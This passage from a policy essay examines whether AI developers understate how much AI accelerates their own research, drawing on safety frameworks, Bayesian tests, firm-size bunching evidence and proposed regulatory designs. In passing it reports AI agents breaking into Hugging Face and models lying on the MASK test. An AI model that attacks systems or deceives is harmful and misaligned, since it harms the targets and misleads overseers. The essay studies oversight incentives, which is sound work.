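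| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | 17 September 2026 | Public, outside organisations and governments | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Customers, regulators and safety researchers |

Google is hard to include in this comparison because its code share covers much more than AI research. In November 2025, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its thresholds for AI research. That finding is also too old to apply to Gemini 4 Carbon, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* placed among the strongest models a year later.

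The table shows the pattern one would expect if a company gave high figures to investors and low ones to regulators, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

### Different measures

The claims and the findings may differ because they measure different things. The claims describe how much work AI does, as a share of code, a count of agent-workdays or a share of tasks. Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5 concerns how fast its models improve, and OpenAI's finding on Astra concerns what one model can do. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when a company reports the same quantity in its claims and its findings.

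The figures in the table do not contradict one another. Suppose AI leads 26 per cent of the work at a company and makes that part ten times faster. If it makes the rest 1.2 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.6. If it makes the rest 1.5 times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.9. The 26 per cent figure is consistent with either result, so it could not show that a reported speed-up of 1.5 was too low.

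OpenAI's two documents are harder to reconcile, because the High threshold concerns help to researchers, and the September post has data on that help. If each agent-workday were worth about a third of an engineer's day, 3.1 of them would equal one engineer for every researcher, which is roughly what High describes. If half of the agents' work were scrap, as Tunguz suggests, the remaining agent-workdays would each have to be worth about two-thirds. Neither value seems absurd. OpenAI had also restricted Astra since early August, so the agents in its figures probably ran mostly on weaker models, and Astra should help more.

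There are also good reasons to think OpenAI's agents fall short of High. The average hides large differences between researchers, whereas the threshold describes help for every researcher. An agent that runs all night on a badly chosen experiment also adds eight hours to the total without advancing research. Still, the published rating is based on tests of the model, and OpenAI could have explained how its data on actual use affected that rating.

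### Inflated claims

Developers may exaggerate in public to attract investors and recruits. Anthropic had reason to impress investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, its listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised by a listing. OpenAI was also raising money in September, and had set its own deadline for its research intern.

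Measures of activity are well suited to exaggeration, because a company can raise its count of agent-workdays by running more agents. Exaggeration would also explain why the claims that attract the most attention, such as the eightfold rise in merged code, are the least informative about the pace of progress.

But both companies published reasons to discount their own figures. METR's outside estimate of the pace of progress is also evidence against this explanation, because it was slightly above Anthropic's published figures. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply.

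McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the review with METR earlier in the year, so it was probably not a response to the listing. A company that expected a high figure would still have been happy to publish it two weeks before selling shares. So inflation seems more likely in the measures of activity than in the estimates of speed.

### Shaded findings

The formal findings could be too low because higher ones would bring duties or unwelcome attention. The clearest evidence for this is METR's judgement that Anthropic's public Risk Report of August understated the acceleration. METR and Anthropic were both estimating the speed of progress, so this comparison doesn't mix different measures.

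Anthropic's findings also depend on one another. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 to be below the threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, and described Claude Opus 5's research ability as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly relies on comparison with a stronger model, since its main conclusion is that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier. This is a sensible way to assess a model that is not the company's best, but if Anthropic judged its best model too leniently, the error would carry over into several later findings.

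In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the critic thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process for judging thresholds was breaking down. He predicted that the process would not reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5. But an unreliable process is not necessarily biased, whereas shading would produce errors that mostly suit the company.

The Astra system card is evidence against a general habit of understatement, because it also rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had already restricted where Astra could run because of the evidence behind that rating, and the computing power it gave to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. However, experiments on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the restrictions did little to slow OpenAI's training work overall.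 OpenAI would also have struggled to deny Astra's hacking skill a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, whereas outsiders know much less about how well a model does research.

OpenAI also had little reason to understate this finding. Because of the cybersecurity rating, it was already building most of the stronger security that the April 2025 framework required at High. Only Critical would have meant a halt, so the notch model predicts little understatement around High and much more around Critical. Astra's test results suggest that Critical is still some way off.

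### High thresholds

Finally, a developer may honestly find that a model is below a threshold because the threshold is very high. A model that works like an intern who needs supervision falls short of a mid-career engineer, and a company can hand a quarter of its research to AI without being close to replacing its research staff. If this explanation is right, the public figures should keep rising for a long time while the formal findings stay the same, as happened at both companies in 2026.

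A high threshold and shading predict the same behavior until a model passes the tests that the developer chose in advance. A developer whose threshold is merely high should then declare it crossed, while one that is shading should find a reason to change the tests.

OpenAI replaced its tests of AI research when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It said that models were close to the maximum score on one old test and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test's conditions. These are good reasons. But harder tests also let a company keep finding that its models fall short of a threshold, so readers need to know how a model did on the old tests and whether the threshold still means the same thing.

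In July, Anthropic raised the rate of progress that its threshold requires. The explanations can therefore overlap, because a developer that writes its own threshold may set it high so that it can truthfully report low findings.

### Sceptics of a large speed-up

Some sceptics think that AI has sped up research only a little, in which case the formal findings are about right and developers have little to understate. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, made this case in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI, however, reported a meaningful improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on its debugging test, though one test with 41 problems can't settle the question.

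The sceptics' best evidence is that large gains in activity have not yet produced an obvious change in independent measures of AI ability, such as the Epoch AI benchmarks that IFP cites. If companies with several times as much effective labour were using it well, their models should be improving noticeably faster. OpenAI has made a milder version of this point, saying that progress will probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

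The sceptics' argument has two weaknesses. Independent benchmarks cover released models, but METR found some of the acceleration at Anthropic in models the company had not released. A steady trend may also hide a contribution from AI if progress would otherwise have slowed. Sceptics can reply that nobody can observe this slower trend, so anyone could use it to explain away a lack of acceleration.

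METR's assessment is the strongest evidence against the sceptics because it rests on Anthropic's internal data. But the range of estimates that Bot Mutiny reports starts at 1.1, which a sceptic could accept. The review also covered only one company, and OpenAI may have gained more or less.

### What a large public figure rules out

How much we can learn from a published figure depends on which kind of understatement we suspect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer is hiding how much of its research AI does. An honest developer would report that AI writes a large share of its code 90 per cent of the time, while one hiding automation would do so perhaps 5 per cent of the time. After seeing such a report, this person should think there is about a 2 per cent chance that the developer is hiding automation.

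A developer that understates its formal findings about speed would lose little by reporting that AI writes a large share of its code, because no threshold depends on that share, so it might report this 80 per cent of the time. The report would then lower the estimated chance that the developer is understating its findings only from 30 to 28 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but most of the public claims would be about as uninformative, because they concern quantities that trigger no obligations.

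Modest public statements are not much better evidence of shading. OpenAI's admission that its agents need help may reassure legislators, but it is also probably true. High figures support both companies' case for regulation as well as their case to investors, so a reader cannot tell from a figure which audience it was meant for.

Actions that have a downside for the developer are more informative. In June, Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help customers build advanced language models. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes the company as citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The limits were at first invisible to users. Anthropic later changed them to send such requests to an Opus model instead.

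Anthropic probably believed that the acceleration was real, since limiting a product that customers pay for would be a strange thing to do merely for publicity. But the limits also hindered its competitors, and Anthropic said openly that it did not want to speed up those most willing to break its terms. The limits don't show whether the company thought its models had made research 1.2 or three times faster, and its threshold depends on the size of the speedup.

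## What evidence could show understatement

A developer will report a low figure if its research has sped up only a little, or if its research has sped up a lot and it wants to hide this. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, a low report should therefore do little to change anyone's mind.

Let p be the probability, before any evidence, that a developer is shading its findings. Let a be the chance that a shading developer would produce the evidence, and b the chance that an honest one would. The new probability is

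pa/(pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the probability p that a developer shades its reports is 0.3. A shading developer reports that its model is below a threshold 80 per cent of the time, rather than always, because it can't plausibly hide the most capable models. An honest developer makes the same report 50 per cent of the time. A below-threshold report then raises the probability of shading from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.35), or 0.41.

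Now suppose someone finds an internal memo that contradicts the report. The chance of this is 40 per cent if the developer is shading and 2 per cent if it is honest. Starting from 0.3 again, the probability rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.014), or 0.90. The memo is much better evidence than the report because a shading developer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to produce the memo, but only 1.6 times as likely to produce the report. A search that finds no memo lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.21.

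Further low reports add little evidence because they are not independent. A model that is far below a threshold in March will probably still be below it in June, so either kind of developer would almost certainly repeat its first finding. If the reports were independent, five in a row would raise the probability to 0.82.

### Internal documents

A memo that contradicts a developer's official estimate is strong evidence of understatement only if honest developers rarely have such memos. In a company with hundreds of researchers, someone has probably written that AI triples their output, whatever the official estimate. Suppose a search of every message would find such a claim at 90 per cent of developers that understate and 50 per cent of honest ones. Finding one would then raise the probability of understatement from 0.3 to only 0.44.

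A more convincing document would report a figure for the same quantity as the public report, predate it, and have reached the people who approved the public report. The strongest evidence would be a draft with a higher figure and a note explaining why someone lowered it. They might have done so because the sample was too small or because they wanted to avoid a hearing, and comparing the published numbers would not show which.

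METR has come closest to running this test, by reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The two versions covered the same subject at the same time, so a difference in method could not explain why the public one stated more confidently that the speed-up was below 2. This is evidence of understatement, but it does not show a motive. METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic gave it the private version.

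### Reports just below a threshold

Bunching is easier to look for because published figures are enough. Economists have studied it in France, where companies take on extra duties once they have 50 employees. In the years studied, these included sharing profits with employees and setting up a works council, an elected body that represents staff. In 2012 France had 1,600 companies with 49 employees and 600 with 50, according to a business lobby's figures in HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*.

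A cluster like this could mean that companies stopped hiring at 49, or that they kept hiring and reported 49. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) took company size as given and estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In its main case, this made the country worse off by 3.4 per cent of GDP.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that the companies were mostly misreporting their size. French companies state their headcount on a tax form, where mistakes carry no tax penalty, and file payroll records for each employee, where mistakes can bring heavy fines. When the researchers calculated each company's headcount from the payroll records, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

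The declared headcount and the headcount implied by payroll often differed even when a company had nothing to gain. Only 10 to 20 per cent of companies declared exactly the headcount that their payroll implied, and about half of companies with fewer than 50 employees declared too few. The share declaring too few jumped to about 70 per cent at the 50-employee threshold, which was evidence of intent. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out one, companies with 51 to leave out two, and so on, bringing the declared figure to 49 each time. Careless errors would not produce that pattern, and companies that declared too many employees did not show it.

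Under-reporting to stay below the threshold was still detectable at companies with more than 70 employees. In the notch model, companies that far above a threshold under-report only if doing so is very easy or crossing the threshold is very burdensome. Under-reporting was easy here because the legal headcount was hard to calculate and a union looking for companies without a works council had to rely on the declared figure. The share of companies with a council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49.

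*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) also compares companies' later growth and concludes that the threshold may have had only a limited effect on it. Some companies may still have stayed small, but the spike in the tax data is poor evidence of how many did.

### Staying below a threshold

An AI developer can also stay below a threshold without misreporting anything. Suppose its threshold is a speed-up of 2.0 and its newest model would raise its speed-up to 2.3. It could keep agents off some projects, or withhold the model from some research teams, and truthfully report 1.9. This is not understatement, and if the threshold exists to prevent dangerous acceleration, it has worked as intended.

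Readers of the report could not tell this developer from one that had reached a speed-up of 2.3 and reported 1.9. A researcher would need records that, like payroll records, a company keeps for other purposes and would find hard to falsify. Bills for computing power and logs of agent use are the best candidates. If the developer was holding back, agent use should level off as the company approached the threshold. If it was underreporting, agent use would probably keep climbing while the reported speed-up stalled. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

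The lower research threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025), it covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. Under the new wording, a company with a very capable model could stay below this threshold by not using the model for research.

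One case outside AI research looks a little like bunching. xAI's safety framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, saying that the limit did not apply to it. Another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, then scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so she presumably means the share of lies. xAI may have shaded the result, but it may equally have trained the model until it lied less, or been lucky.

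Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical threshold, to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Reluctance to declare the critical threshold crossed would produce this pattern, but so would an early warning that works properly.

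There are far too few reports to settle the matter with statistics. If companies were equally likely to fall on either side of a line, chance could not produce 1,600 on one side and 600 on the other. The same proportions among 11 reports would be eight below the threshold and three above, and a fair coin gives at least eight heads in 11 tosses about 11 per cent of the time. Five developers publishing four reports a year would need a long time to produce even 11 that were close to a threshold, and most of the thresholds would probably have changed by then.

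### Thresholds rewritten before a model arrives

When a developer rewrites a threshold or replaces a test shortly before a model would have crossed it, outsiders can see the change but may not know the reason. Anthropic's explanation for its July change, for example, was sensible but also convenient for the company. To test for understatement, a researcher needs the old and new wording, the dates, and the new model's results on the old tests.

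Watchorn and Frederiksen, who sit on the board of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, think Google may have made such a change. They claim that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, "may have reached" Google's critical threshold for cyberattacks as it was before the September revision.

Google's documents confirm that the threshold changed. In February it covered a model that could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their overall cost tenfold or more. In September it covered a model that gave enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Someone could check whether costs fell tenfold, but the newer wording depends on what Google's experts consider severe. Watchorn and Frederiksen do not mention that Google also dropped a second cyber threshold, for models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations.

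Gemini 3 Pro also scored much higher than earlier models on a set of hard security challenges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported a score of four out of 12 for Deep Think in August. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported 11 out of 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, against six for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack. It completed none, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical threshold. Google published the results of both sets, so it did not hide the improvement on the old one.

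Failing the new challenges does not show that Gemini 3 Pro was below the old threshold. Suppose a model does every step of an attack for almost nothing, except one that needs a human and makes up 5 per cent of the usual cost. The model would fail every test that required a complete attack, yet it would cut the cost about 20-fold, enough to meet the old threshold. If the human step made up 15 per cent, the cost would fall less than sevenfold and the model would be below the threshold. Google's experts had estimated the cost of each stage of past attacks and how much AI might save, but the company published no overall saving for Gemini 3 Pro. The public evidence therefore supports no stronger claim than Watchorn and Frederiksen's "may have".

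The evidence of a motive is weak. Both versions of the framework recommended the same level of security for a model that reached the cyber threshold, and Google's protections already met that level in August. The company was also applying safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Crossing the threshold would have required a formal safety case before release and brought some unwelcome headlines, but the notch model predicts little understatement when the added burden is this small.

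The timing is weak evidence too. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. A model released on a random date would have roughly a one in four chance of arriving within two months of a revision. Even if a company that wanted to avoid a threshold always rewrote the framework in the two months before a release, the timing could raise the probability of shading only from 0.3 to about 0.6. Google now promises to update the framework at least once a year, so such coincidences will continue.

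The clearer case of reclassification is in Google's findings on biological and similar weapons. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical threshold, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Yet under the September framework, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold.

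Google explained that the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google may be right, since benchmark scores are a poor guide to what an unskilled person could do in a laboratory. Google DeepMind (2025) had said in September that it was sharpening its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest controls. But after the standard changed, a model that did at least as well on these benchmarks received a lower rating. Google disclosed this and kept its safeguards, which a company trying to avoid the cost of safeguards would have had no reason to do.

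The September revision also changed the thresholds for AI research in both directions. It removed the February version's example of substantial acceleration, which was a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace. But it probably made the higher threshold easier to reach, since a model now needs to automate only the work of any one team rather than the whole AI research process. A company rewriting its rules only to avoid crossing the thresholds would not have made that second change.

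A developer can also keep the wording unchanged and interpret it narrowly. According to Gallagher, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and critics thought this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. OpenAI avoided some consequences of the high rating but still reported it, so it did not understate the finding.

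The most direct way to test a rewrite is to judge the new model by both the old and new wording. Google could have published such a judgement for Gemini 3 Pro, which would have settled most of this dispute.

### Signs from outside the company

A researcher could compare a developer's reported speed-up with how fast its released models improve, how often it releases them, and how many researchers it employs. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how developers divide their computing power. Outsiders would have reason to suspect understatement if a company reported almost no speed-up while its models improved twice as fast as before with no more staff.

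Faster growth in computing power could be an innocent explanation for faster progress. Anthropic estimated that computing power grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. If it grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 17.6-fold a year, effective scaling would run 1.4 times as fast without any help from AI. A 1.4-fold acceleration measured by outsiders would therefore be consistent with a developer's report of no AI speed-up. Release dates are even less useful, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

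The test also doesn't measure progress in unreleased models, so companies may have had acceleration to understate even though Epoch AI's benchmarks show none recently.

Outsiders can more easily detect that a company has not reported on a model at all. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published a new risk assessment. Google replied that the Gemini 3 Pro assessment applied and that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. If she is right, users had access to a new model for a week while Google relied on an older model's assessment.

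### Comparing developers

The political cost hypothesis predicts that developers with more to lose from regulation will report less acceleration. No one appears to have tried to test this. A researcher would have to classify developers by how much they have to lose before looking at their figures, and then persuade them all to measure the same thing.

With so few developers, even a perfect match between exposure and low reported speed-ups would prove little. Suppose the two most exposed of five developers report the two lowest speed-ups. If exposure made no difference, this would still happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two developers from five. With three exposed developers out of six, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 20, which only just reaches the usual standard of significance, and a single developer out of order would make the result miss it.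 Several reports from each company would not help much, because a company tends to use the same method each time.

The matched-firm design that accounting researchers use would not solve the problem, because every frontier AI company is under political scrutiny. A smaller developer might be free of that scrutiny, but its research would probably also be slower for other reasons.

Comparing one developer with itself before and after a political event avoids this difficulty, but other changes in the same period make it hard to isolate the event's effect. Between July and September 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a senator opened an inquiry, employees called for a slower pace, and new models came out every few weeks. If a company's reported speed-up had fallen in October, a researcher could not have told which of these events caused the drop, or whether the company had only changed how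 it measured.

### Measuring again

An outsider with the developer's data can repeat the measurement. METR did this at Anthropic, but its results varied widely with the method, so a gap between an outsider's estimate and the developer's could come entirely from an honest difference in method.

The outsider can reduce this problem by first reproducing the developer's figure and then changing one choice at a time. If the outsider applies the developer's method to the same data and gets a different figure, the developer has made a mistake or left something out. If the figures match, the outsider can then check whether the developer's choices tend to push the figure in one direction.

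This approach gets more evidence from a single company than counting its reports does. The earlier list had seven choices, from the baseline to the people a company surveys. If an honest developer were equally likely to pick the option that gives the lower or the higher speed-up each time, it would pick the lower one in all seven less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice the choices are not independent, and the lower option is sometimes better. A cautious research team might also choose low every time because it dislikes hype. But such a team should be just as cautious when caution calls for a higher figure, for example when it estimates how likely a model is to cause harm. Caution is therefore a weaker excuse for a company that heavily discounts both its speed-up and its risks.

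Google would be a good company to examine in this way. Its finding that Gemini 3 Pro had not substantially accelerated AI progress relied on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people several hours. Google ran five of the seven tasks, and the model scored well below the alert threshold for automation. Google inferred that the model could not yet speed up research much. The September framework also allowed Google to use data on its own progress, but the published reasoning cites only the benchmark. AI can help researchers a great deal without being able to replace them, so Google's records of how quickly its models were improving would be a more direct test than RE-Bench.

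## Changing what follows from a high report

Outsiders will seldom be able to prove that a developer understated its research speed-up, so it may be easier to reduce the incentive to understate. In the notch model, a developer facing a threshold of 2.0, a crossing cost C of $50 million and a k of 400 understates any speed-up between 2.0 and 2.5. The legislature or developer that writes the rules can narrow that range by lowering C or by tying the cost to something other than the reported speed-up.

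### Reporting without a penalty

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to go ahead after a finding of high risk, except in the narrow circumstances described earlier. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, it has to describe the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead.

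Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that people writing a safety case start from the premise that the company has met a standard, whereas people writing a Risk Report only have to describe the risk, "whatever it is".

If $42 million of the developer's $50 million cost comes from keeping its own promises and the other $8 million comes from the press and politicians, dropping the promises cuts C to 8. The square root of 16/400 is 0.2, so the developer then understates only speed-ups between 2.0 and 2.2. It still understates those because it cannot waive the cost that the press and politicians impose.

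Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains some evidence of candour. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The critic thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but now thinks that Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, assuming it did not leave out the worst (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

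The reports have done less well on AI research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic concluded its threshold had not been met but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. That was candid, yet METR still judged that the public version understated the acceleration. The remaining political cost may have affected the wording, or Anthropic may have read uncertain data more cautiously than METR did. We can't compare the report with the one Anthropic would have written if a pause had depended on it.

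The main objection is that reporting a high risk protects no one if nothing follows from the report. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They expect a much weaker reaction when a company reports unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway. In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate and, as Axios reports, did not broadly slow development.

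Protection then depends on readers acting on the report, which brings the original problem back. C is lowest when nobody acts on what a developer discloses. If a frank report led to a hearing or a blocked release, C would rise and the next report would probably be less frank.

Anthropic tries to replace the lost pressure with safety goals with deadlines. For example, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats. A developer gains nothing by understating its speed-up if its duties are due on the same date whatever it reports.

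However, Anthropic sets its own deadlines and judges its own progress. It finished one goal on testing its safeguards more than two months early. It moved the deadline for some ambitious security research from May to September to free resources for other security work, and in October judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goals, though it had not focused on the physical controls. It also retired a goal on alignment. Fixed dates also don't move earlier when AI progress speeds up. Anthropic thinks AI could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for a broad improvement in security is July.

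### Several small steps

Another way to reduce the incentive is to replace one large set of duties with several small ones. Suppose the developer takes on duties worth $10 million at each of five speed-ups (1.5, 1.75, 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5) instead of duties worth $50 million at 2.0. At each step, shading pays only if the true figure is above the threshold by less than

√(2 × 10/400) ≈ 0.22

With one large step, the distance was 0.5. A developer with a true speed-up of 2.3 used to report just under 2.0 and avoid duties worth $50 million. It now reports just under 2.25 and avoids duties worth $10 million.

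Smaller steps make each understatement smaller but also make understatement more common. The five ranges in which the developer understates cover 1.1 points of speed-up in total, instead of 0.5. If the true speed-up is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 3.0, the developer hides the same amount on average under either scheme. But the average value of the duties it avoids falls by more than half, and no single report is badly wrong.

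Small steps help much more if understating carries a fixed risk. In the earlier example, the developer expected to lose $32 million from the chance of exposure, but still gained by understating speed-ups of up to 2.3. With $10 million steps, avoiding one step would not justify that loss, and understating by enough to avoid four or five would cost over $100 million, so the developer would report accurately at every speed-up. In practice, a small understatement is harder to expose and probably does less damage to trust, so its expected loss would be smaller. If that loss fell below $10 million, the developer would start understating again.

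*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers strengthen security and control of their AI agents step by step as automation grows, while tracking signs such as how much code the agents write and how helpful staff find them. It places one threshold at the point where a company would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. But it calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer would face no automatic penalty for reporting that it had reached one.

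Some duties are hard to split into steps. For example, a fifth of the security needed to stop a state's hackers may not stop any of them. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so developers would have to start the early steps long before the danger arrived, and would pay for them even if it never did. More thresholds also mean more judgements to dispute and more definitions to rewrite.

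### Making the developer prove it is below the threshold

Rules can also decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Normally a developer has extra duties only once the evidence shows that it has crossed a threshold. If the burden of proof is reversed, the developer has those duties unless it can show that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

Suppose a developer's estimate of its speed-up could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, and the threshold is 2.0. Under the normal rule, the duties start when the estimate passes 2.5, because the evidence then shows a crossing. Under the reversed rule, they start when the estimate passes 1.5, because the developer can no longer rule out a crossing. If the developer measured less carefully and the error grew to 0.8, the duties would start at 2.8 under the normal rule and at 1.2 under the reversed one.

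Weak evidence therefore saves the developer money under the normal rule and costs it money under the reversed one. Under the reversed rule, a developer with an estimate of 1.7 could avoid $50 million of duties by cutting its error to 0.2, so it would have good reason to pay for better measurement. At present levels of uncertainty, the choice of rule makes a large difference. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so if duties began at 2.0, Anthropic would owe none under the normal rule and all of them under the reversed one.

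Reversing the burden does not reduce C, but it moves the understatement to lower speed-ups, where it does less harm. With an error of 0.5, the line is effectively 1.5, so the developer understates speed-ups between 1.5 and 2.0 and declares anything higher. The developer could still overstate the precision of its estimate, but it would need data to support that claim.

Anthropic's policy put the burden on the company in this way from October 2024. The company followed the rule in May 2025, when the extra safeguards were manageable, but dropped it before the rule could force a pause of several years.

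A reversed burden of proof therefore works better with modest duties than with a single drastic one. It is also less precise, because the duties will apply to developers that are below the threshold but cannot prove it. Models tend to become too capable for the tests that could show they are safe, so in time the duties would apply to almost every leading developer. A reassuring finding would then relieve a developer of little, as was already true for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6.

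The reversal is also weak if the developer judges its own proof. Karnofsky says that if governments asked, he would suggest a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers have to make the case that their risks are low. That system would need officials with the skill and power to reject a poor case.

### Duties based on computing power or spending

Existing state and EU laws avoid some of this problem by tying duties to computing power. A developer that has passed 10²⁶ operations has the same duties whether it reports a speed-up of 1.1 or 3, so those duties give it no reason to understate the speed-up.

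A developer may instead understate the computing power it used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several ways to do so. A developer can train several versions of a model, keep the best and count only that one. It can also leave out a "teacher" model whose answers it used for training. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for the model, but according to the paper, that figure excluded the cost of its more powerful teacher model.

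Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the final version of a model, 0.3 × 10²⁶ on versions it discards and 0.4 × 10²⁶ on a teacher model. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but counting only the final version puts the model below the 10²⁶ threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

One proposal is to count everything a developer spends on building a model, with two exemptions. The developer could leave out resources that others publish for free, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security threats. Developers could abuse both exemptions. A developer could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource, so the proposal would count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the previous six months. A developer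 could also describe work that makes a model more capable as safety work, so the proposal calls for itemised reports that officials can audit.

They would also set separate thresholds for money and computing power, because a developer can trade one for the other. Buying human-written data costs money but uses no computing power, while generating data with a model is cheap but uses a lot of it. Even with these rules, some cases remain unclear, such as basic research that later contributes to several models. AI agents doing general research around the clock would presumably raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

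Even an accurate count is a poor measure of research speed-up. Two companies with the same computing power may use AI very differently, and all the leading developers will be above the threshold anyway.

A speed-up can even lower the number of operations needed to train a model. Anthropic estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year, so a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ a year later. If AI doubled the pace, the yearly gain would be 2.8 × 2.8, or about 7.8 times, and the same model would take less than 0.3 × 10²⁶. Developers usually use such savings to train bigger models, so the leaders would still be covered, but a smaller company could train a dangerously capable model without crossing the threshold.

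Adding other inputs closes some of these gaps. MEXC's *Anthropic proposes new AI policy frameworks for frontier model safety* reports that Anthropic's proposed rules use thresholds of 10²⁵ operations, $500 million in annual AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Of these, research spending is the closest measure of AI research, but it also rises when salaries or chip prices do. Inputs are therefore better for deciding which companies must report than for deciding how much protection their models need.

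### The same duties for every large developer

One disadvantage of declaring a crossing is that competitors do not have to follow. Anthropic says it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, the company should push harder for regulation.

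In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for all companies that build the most capable models, including tests for a defined set of catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, AI that automates its own research is one of the four risks.

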